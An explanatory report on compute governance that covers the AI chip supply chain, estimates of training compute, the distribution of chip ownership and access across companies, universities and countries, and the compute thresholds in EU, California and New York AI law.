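# Compute governance: how access to AI chips and high-performance computing is distributed, and why it matters for AI oversight

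## What AI computing power is and why governments can control it

Compute governance means influencing how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) through their access to computing power. "Compute" refers to both computing power and the chips that supply it. Governments already practise compute governance when they subsidise chip factories, restrict exports of advanced chips to rival states, or pay for researchers' computing time. These policies are possible because building an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power them.

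### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip (or accelerator) is a processor that does many calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed to draw computer graphics. AI researchers began using them around 2010 to 2012 because neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, mostly do multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. Analysts often count different chips in "H100-equivalents", using the American company Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit.

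One chip is far too slow to build a large AI model. High-performance computing (HPC) means linking many processors with fast networks so that they can work on a single problem, as in the supercomputers that forecast the weather. An AI cluster is one such machine. Its chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so the network between them matters almost as much as the chips themselves.

Developers use these machines for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs a huge quantity of text through it, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. With millions of users, however,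 inference takes the larger share of the world's AI computing.

### From chip design to cloud customer

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain for AI chips. At the time, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells those machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

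The printed circuit (the "logic die") then needs memory beside it. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the stacked high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. A separate manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins logic and memory into one unit. The *FAQ* from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware and models, describes TSMC as essentially in control of the main packaging process too. Supply has turned out to be tightest in memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. The rest of the logic dies went into phones, personal computers and other products. Packaging lines are therefore a better place to count new AI chips than fabrication plants.

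Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centres. Most AI developers rent chips by the hour from a cloud company and use them over the internet. The hardware stays in the cloud company's building, so the company can see how many chips each customer is using and can cut any of them off.

### How much computing a model needs

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For most language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

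training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. As Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so for these the rule should count only the active parameters.

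For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the example is small by current standards.

Training time depends on the speed of the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second. No training run reaches this peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of it. If each chip achieves about 40%, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training the model takes 1.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 4.2 million chip-hours. A cluster of 1,000 chips would finish in 174 days, while a university group with four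 chips would need about 119 years.

At the roughly $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues estimated for renting an H100 in 2023, training would cost about $23 million. The same four chips that could never train the model can run it, since 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, and four H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece hold 320. Proposals for controlling AI through chips concentrate on training because a single server is enough to use a model once someone has copied it.

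### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Besides compute, AI needs data to learn from, algorithms (the methods and code by which it learns) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to act on, because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because a few companies dominate its supply chain.

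Compute is detectable because it is bulky. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It needs construction permits, a large power connection and a building that can be the size of several football fields, which satellites can photograph. A dataset or an algorithm sits on a disk and leaves no such trace. But a photograph of a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing, and most data centres do work unrelated to AI. A determined state could also build one underground.

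Chips are excludable, which means that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Capacity that one user is using is also unavailable to anyone else at that time. Published data and algorithms have neither feature, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost and the original owner still has them. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Secrecy protects an algorithm only until somebody publishes it, steals it or works it out independently.

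The arithmetic above relied on the third property, quantifiability. Chips have published speeds, inspectors can count them, and cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill customers. Data is harder to measure because a trillion tokens of good text and a trillion tokens of junk have the same length. There is also no accepted unit for the quality of an algorithm or the talent of a researcher. But measuring computing power accurately requires good records. Where a developer discloses little, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, Epoch AI classes its own estimate as speculative, meaning the true figure could plausibly be about 31 times higher or lower. Governments that want better numbers have to require companies to report them.

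The concentrated supply chain also makes computing power easier to control. Only a few companies make the chips, the machinery used to produce them and their memory, so a government can count or stop chips at a few points. Data and algorithms are harder to control because data comes from all over the internet and any capable researcher may come up with a better algorithm.

Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and also the trained model that comes out at the end, as follows:

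| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but the overall ranking is hard to dispute. How much control the properties give in practice is more open to dispute, because a regulator can know where a cluster is without knowing what its owner is training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical mechanisms, observes that policies built on this argument tend to assume, rather than demonstrate, that the necessary monitoring will work.

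The advantage may also shrink with time. In 2026 most AI computing power was still in relatively few large data centres, and Barnett judged the supply chain extremely concentrated. But algorithms keep improving, so the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. After two years at the lower rate, the university group with four chips would need 13 years instead of 119 to match the model in the example. At the higher rate, it would need 12 days.

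Sastry and colleagues reply that efficiency gains help the largest developers too. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will come from the few organisations with the most chips, and governments can still reach those organisations. This argument is persuasive if the concern is the most capable models, but much less so if a fixed level of ability is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, because that level becomes cheaper to reach every year regardless of what the leading developers do. Some specialised systems already need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a sixtieth of the example above. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls do not suit models of this size, since any rule that covered a dangerous one would also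 cover a great many harmless ones.

### Three uses of compute in policy

Governments can use control over compute to find out who is developing AI, direct resources to chosen users, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues call these visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Governments can gain visibility by requiring companies to report large clusters. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any very large cluster they acquired. Before that, officials usually learned of a new frontier model when the public did. Regulators can use such reports to identify which companies to ask about safety, but not to determine whether a model is safe.

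Allocation can be as simple as giving computing time to people who could not otherwise afford it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) cites the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the US government gives researchers access to computing. A government can also favour particular kinds of work, such as public health, clean energy or defences against the misuse of AI. Sastry and colleagues discuss a more extreme form of allocation, a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most new AI chips and release them faster or slower to set the pace of the whole field. They note that societies rarely trust policymakers with that kind of power.

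Enforcement could be built into the hardware. Training a large model depends on fast connections among thousands of chips, so a manufacturer might build chips that communicate at full speed only with a small, fixed group of others. A buyer could then run models and do small-scale research, but could not assemble the chips into a cluster fit for frontier training. This would be a much narrower restriction than refusing to sell the chips. No such chips existed when the idea was proposed in 2024, and the proposal described hardware enforcement in general as highly speculative.

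### Dangers of controlling AI through compute

The same authors warn that these powers could do serious harm, and privacy is among their main concerns. So much of life runs through computers that monitoring computation closely can expose a person's health or politics, or a company's trade secrets. A chip handles only a stream of very simple instructions, which don't show what a job is for, so an official who wanted to know might ask to see the customer's code and data. There are less intrusive signs, such as network traffic. Clusters that serve users exchange traffic with the internet constantly, while those used for training mostly read data stored on site. These signs can separate training from inference without opening anyone's files, although they reveal little about a model's purpose.

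Information that a regulator collects can also leak. A government file on who is training what, and with how many chips, would attract spies and commercial rivals, and employees who moved between the regulator and the companies could take the information with them. A reporting rule that covers a handful of giant projects today will impose costs on ordinary businesses later if compute use keeps growing and nobody revises the rule. Export restrictions give the countries they target a reason to build their own chip industry, and if those countries succeed, they would break up the concentrated supply chain that the controls depend on.

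The largest danger Sastry and colleagues describe is concentration of power. An authority that decides who may use large amounts of compute decides, in effect, who may build the most capable AI. Officials could abuse that position, companies could lobby to use it against competitors, and an authoritarian government could use it to entrench itself. Technical controls carry a similar risk, because an attacker might seize a mechanism that lets a regulator switch off chips remotely. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which could gain from rules that keep newcomers out. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise this concern themselves in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, and call the suspicion healthy.

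Their main safeguard is to exempt small users. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule limited to large clusters of them would not affect the computers that most people use. They also recommend reviewing every threshold at least once a year, collecting as little information as possible, and letting regulated people and firms challenge decisions in court. The exemption for small users works only while consumer hardware remains a poor substitute for AI chips. If developers learn to train powerful models on large numbers of linked gaming GPUs, regulators will have to either leave such training unregulated or monitor equipment that ordinary people own.

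## Who owns and who uses AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Analysts call these companies the hyperscalers. Google, the largest owner, has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nearly 4 million of those (estimates range from 3.1 to 4.5 million) come from tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs itself.

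### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

No public register lists who owns which chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, such as one from the research firm Omdia that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000.

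Epoch AI then compares the result with each company's spending on buildings and equipment. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget, even though AI was presumably driving the budget up. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It counts the chips that Google and Amazon design as owned by those companies, and all of Huawei's chips as Chinese-owned.

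The 71% figure comes from a chain of estimates and could easily be off by a few points. The unit also adds some uncertainty, because Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while real performance also depends on the job, the memory and the network. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The ownership figures also include chips that nobody is using yet. They count a chip once its maker books the sale, which may be when it reaches a server assembler, and installation can take months more. Epoch AI puts total sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. That would mean between a fifth and two-fifths of the computing power counted as owned was in transit or waiting for installation.

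### Developers that rent their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own almost none of the chips they use. In 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, so the ownership figures list its computing power under those two companies. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own enormous numbers of chips, but the labs get only part of them. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's internal systems, such as those that select advertisements.

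Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives estimates of what five developers were actually using for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
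| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis.

The OpenAI figure is based on the company's disclosure that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. To convert power to chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI has the same mix of chips as Nvidia had recently been selling. The mix matters because newer chips do more work per watt. One megawatt runs about 690 H100s, including the servers around them. It runs only about 480 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, but these equal about 1,210 H100s because each GB200 is worth 2.53 H100s. As a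 check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate based on power.

The Anthropic figure is less well supported because it relies mostly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source. That capacity would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have paid less per chip, since it relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google, or it may have added most of its capacity late in the year. A total above 1 million H100-equivalents is still plausible, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 by then.

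The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the world's running chips if 16 million were running, and about half if only 12 million were. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had similarly concluded in May that the five probably had less than half. Recommender systems for feeds and advertisements probably use a good deal of the rest, as do smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

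The developers' share may be growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an Epoch AI example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world total, and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doubts that the industry could sustain such growth for long without a dramatic change in the economy.

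Chips can also change users without being moved. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

### Countries

American companies build data centres in many countries, so the ownership figures do not show which countries the chips are in. The newest figures on location come from customs records and estimates of domestic chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

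An older estimate, based on a list of known AI clusters, gave the United States about three-quarters of the total and China 15% in May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the list, estimated that it covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The two methods are very different but agree on the American share, which is reassuring. The Chinese share is less certain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power.

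These totals include little detail about smaller countries. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map computing power that anyone can rent in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). In October 2023, they used the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to list every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres where customers can choose to run their work. They also noted which of Nvidia's main AI chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101, in 30 countries, had such chips.

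They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- **Compute North:** 17 countries and territories had the A100 (released in 2020) or the H100 (2023), which are suitable for training advanced models.
- **Compute South:** 13 had only the V100 (2017), which is more useful for running models than for training them.
- **Compute Desert:** everywhere else, including nine countries with cloud regions but none of these chips.

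China had more regions with AI chips than the United States (27 to 22), but most of the Chinese regions offered V100s and none had H100s. Of the nine regions in the world with H100s, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

The method's main weakness is that it records which chips a region has, not how many. Cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give numbers. They generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip, so the real gap was likely wider than the map shows. The census also left out Google's TPUs, private clusters and government supercomputers, which leads to some odd results. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is in the Compute South. So is Switzerland, although its universities were about to get access to 10,000 H100s through a national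 programme, as a Swiss researcher told Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024).

The same Oxford group has since repeated the count with three European cloud companies added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions counted had AI chips. These 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The United States had 26 of the regions with AI chips, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. In 2023, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s. The list of companies changed between the two counts, and the chips that qualified may have changed too, so the difference does not establish a decline.

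ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, draws on the same research. It reports that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. In many countries with a cloud region, a foreign company therefore runs the data centres.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has now automated the count. Its software queries the cloud companies' systems and rates each location by its best chip. The software does not yet cover Oracle or CoreWeave, both of which supply OpenAI, and it cannot measure how many chips a location has. The top rating covers everything from the A100 to Nvidia's much newer B300, so a location with a few A100s gets the same rating as one with thousands of B300s.

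A June 2026 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, looked for large concentrations of chips and found none publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. All three had been in the Compute North in 2023, each with a single region that offered A100s. Europe's major AI data centres on public record appeared to have less computing power combined than the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. Developers in a Compute North country can rent a suitable chip nearby, but the country may not have enough chips to train a leading model.

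### American universities and national supercomputers

The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, gives researchers time on supercomputers through a programme called ACCESS, which replaced XSEDE in September 2022. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) analysed both programmes' usage logs from 2014 to 2023. R1 universities, those in the highest category of research activity, accounted for 70.8% of users and 77.3% of usage.

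Based on these two percentages, the average R1 user consumed only about 1.4 times as much as the average user elsewhere. Most of the gap between R1 universities and other institutions comes from the number of people using the systems. Some gap is to be expected, since R1 universities do more research, but the logs cover only people who got access, not those who applied and failed or never heard of the programme.

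Use is far more concentrated among individuals. From September 2022 to December 2023, about a tenth of the roughly 11,500 users accounted for about 90% of the computing time. The top tenth of project leaders accounted for slightly under 80%. These figures cover only batch jobs, which wait in a queue until processors are free. They also leave out most casual users, because the logs count each "science gateway", a website that offers ready-made scientific tools, as one user. More than 35,000 people ran jobs through these gateways but together used only 3% of the computing time, so counting them individually would make use look even more concentrated.

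Unequal use is not necessarily unfair, because some research needs far more computing than other research. Most users submitted fewer than 50 jobs, but the logs do not show which of them needed little computing and which could not get more.

These systems mostly did work other than AI, which is the bigger problem for anyone using the record to study AI. GPU jobs were still a small part of the total, although their share had tripled in three years. White and colleagues think AI software explains much of that growth. The record is good evidence about scientific computing in general but weaker evidence about AI chips. It is also getting old, though *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it in November 2026.

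It also omits the clusters that universities buy themselves. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including the University of Florida's HiPerGator AI, Purdue's Gautschi and a $45 million system with 760 H100-generation GPUs that Texas A&M was buying. The largest belong mostly to R1 universities, so counting these clusters would probably make the distribution more unequal. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much computing power as the Texas A&M system would provide. Shu and colleagues estimate that computing power grows by about 18% a year at universities, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. They also suggest using idle campus GPUs, but none of the counts here includes how many hours a university's chips go unused.

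### How many GPUs an academic can use

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed AI researchers by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. They received replies from 50 people at 35 institutions around the world, most of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for renting from a cloud company, which is understandable because a machine with eight A100s cost about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years, compared with less than $200,000 to buy.

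In a survey of 50 volunteers, two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at three out of five or lower. Several complained of long waits for a GPU, and one said the wait could reach two or three days. At 41% of respondents' institutions, the cluster could not link several machines for one job. The sample is small, and people who are short of GPUs may have been keener to answer.

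"Four GPUs" can also mean very different things. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few steps of training on each type of chip, with the most efficient settings they could find, and calculated how long a full run would take on four of them:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Days to train a 1-billion-parameter model | Days to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (desktop) | 24 GB | 77 | 1,769 |
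| A6000 (workstation) | 48 GB | 40 | 819 |
| A100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 18 | 170 |
| H100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 8 | 69 |

The larger model would take the group with desktop chips nearly five years and the group with H100s about ten weeks. Both models are tiny by commercial standards. The researchers are still fairly optimistic, because the smaller model originally took 64 GPUs three days, and careful settings bring it within reach of an ordinary university group with A100s.

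*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports answers from 229 people who work on language AI, in universities and companies, about how many GPUs they could use. Fifteen of them had access to 86% of the total, while the 88% with the fewest GPUs had less than 10% between them.

A later study suggests that four GPUs was still typical. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. These figures cover only the roughly one in six papers that stated how many GPUs they used, so the team also surveyed 229 lead authors. In the 140 cases where the team could compare an author's answer with the paper,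 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments that they left out of the final version.

Academics led 4,851 of the roughly 6,500 papers that the team reviewed, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and industry researchers led 1,425. So people can publish good work with a handful of chips, but the number of chips they have may influence what they work on. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of building a model, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations, although such institutions have other advantages, including reputation. A study of finished papers also misses anyone who dropped a project for lack of chips.

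Much less information is available on researchers outside rich countries. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex work, while the rest rely on limited free tools. By the same account, they wait six days for a result that takes 30 minutes in a G7 country. These figures are second-hand, and the size of the difference must depend heavily on the task.

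## Using training compute to decide which AI developers are supervised

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI developers to supervise. Each has set a compute threshold above which legal duties begin. The threshold is a proxy for danger, based on the assumption that the few models trained with an enormous amount of compute are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before.

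### How a threshold works

A developer estimates how much compute the training will take. It can multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, or multiply the number of chips by their actual speed and running time. It then adds the compute used in later stages of training. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. The EU also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. If the total is above the legal threshold, the duties apply.

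The example model from earlier, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall below all three thresholds. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below both states' thresholds.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
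| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million a year |
| Start of duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft | Publish a report on each frontier model; large developers also publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |

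The EU presumes that a model trained with more compute than the threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it could do harm on the scale of the whole European market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

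California's law divides developers into two tiers. Any "frontier developer" must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The most demanding duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers* describes the 24-hour rule for emergencies, which applies to both tiers. New York's law is similar, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with those of California and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

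### The case for thresholds

The clearest advantage of using training compute is that a company knows roughly how much a model will need before training begins, because it has to reserve chips months ahead. Nobody can test a model's abilities that early. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it "intends to use" enough compute. The estimate can still change, because companies often keep training a model after its first release, and a model that started below the threshold may end up above it.

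Compute is also easy for developers to measure, because they already have the records, but much harder for anyone else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* looked at the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

Even honestly reported figures can mislead, because the laws count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Chips usually work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the researcher Vladimir Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A company training with 8-bit numbers could therefore report about four times as much compute as one using 16-bit numbers on the same number of Rubin chips for the same time.

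Thresholds do spare small developers. At the speed and 2023 rental price used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $39 million and one of 10^26 about $390 million. The 760-GPU system that Texas A&M was buying would have to run continuously for just over a year to reach the EU's threshold, and for more than ten years to reach California's. Prices have changed since 2023, but not enough to bring an ordinary university group or small business near either threshold.

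Whether a threshold stays useful depends on who can change it. The Commission can amend the EU's figure itself to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In California, an early version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and told the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also excluded all models below the compute threshold. Only the legislature can act on the department's advice. The department must look for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

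### More efficient algorithms

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and pointed out that both American thresholds are set at exactly 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks algorithms are improving so quickly that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than that on any model.

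This is the strongest evidence against the current US thresholds. California requires a transparency report for each frontier model, so a leading model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP needs none, even if its developer is subject to the law because of another model. A developer that never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law.

However, McCandlish said "most" and did not name the models. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. But Nesov also guesses that improvements made in 2026 have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third, so matching Fable 5 today would take only about 10^26.

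The earlier estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranged from 3-fold to 60-fold. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 FLOP in about two years at the lower rate, or in about seven months at the higher rate. A fixed threshold therefore gradually stops covering abilities that it used to cover.

Regulators could change the threshold, but there is no agreement on whether to raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues, whose advice *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites, recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because the compute used for frontier models had been doubling about every six months. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower American threshold of 10^25 for large developers. A regulator who wants to supervise only the few largest projects should raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one worried about a particular dangerous ability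 should lower it as that ability takes less compute to achieve, so no single threshold can serve both aims. For large developers, 10^25 looks safer for now, since the revenue test already protects small firms and the threshold's main purpose is to cover leading models.

### Learning from a stronger model

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured the effect in its 2025 report on R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model with reinforcement learning instead.

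The student model gets much of the benefit of the teacher's training, but the compute spent on that training doesn't count towards the student's total. The EU does count the compute used to generate artificial training data, but this adds little. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Assuming the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, generating them took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of the EU threshold.

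A law can cover distilled models explicitly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. It would not have covered DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, which must have cost far less to distill.

Defenders of thresholds can also point out that distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. If training that model takes more compute than the threshold, regulators learn about its new abilities when they first appear. They may then have some time to prepare before copies made with less compute spread. This is a reasonable defence of thresholds as an early warning, although a threshold gives regulators no control over whoever makes the copies.

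### Compute spent outside the final training run

A threshold counts the compute that goes into one model, but developers use much of their compute for other things. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of the models it released. According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan argues that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning, but that the total for a single model is no longer a good guide to what the model can do.

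Some developers also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, as OpenAI has done with its reasoning models since o1 in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but not the extra compute used to answer questions.

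This matters little for a model above the threshold, since its developer is already supervised and evaluators can run the model on each test for as long as they like. The problem is a model below the threshold that becomes dangerous when someone runs it for long enough.

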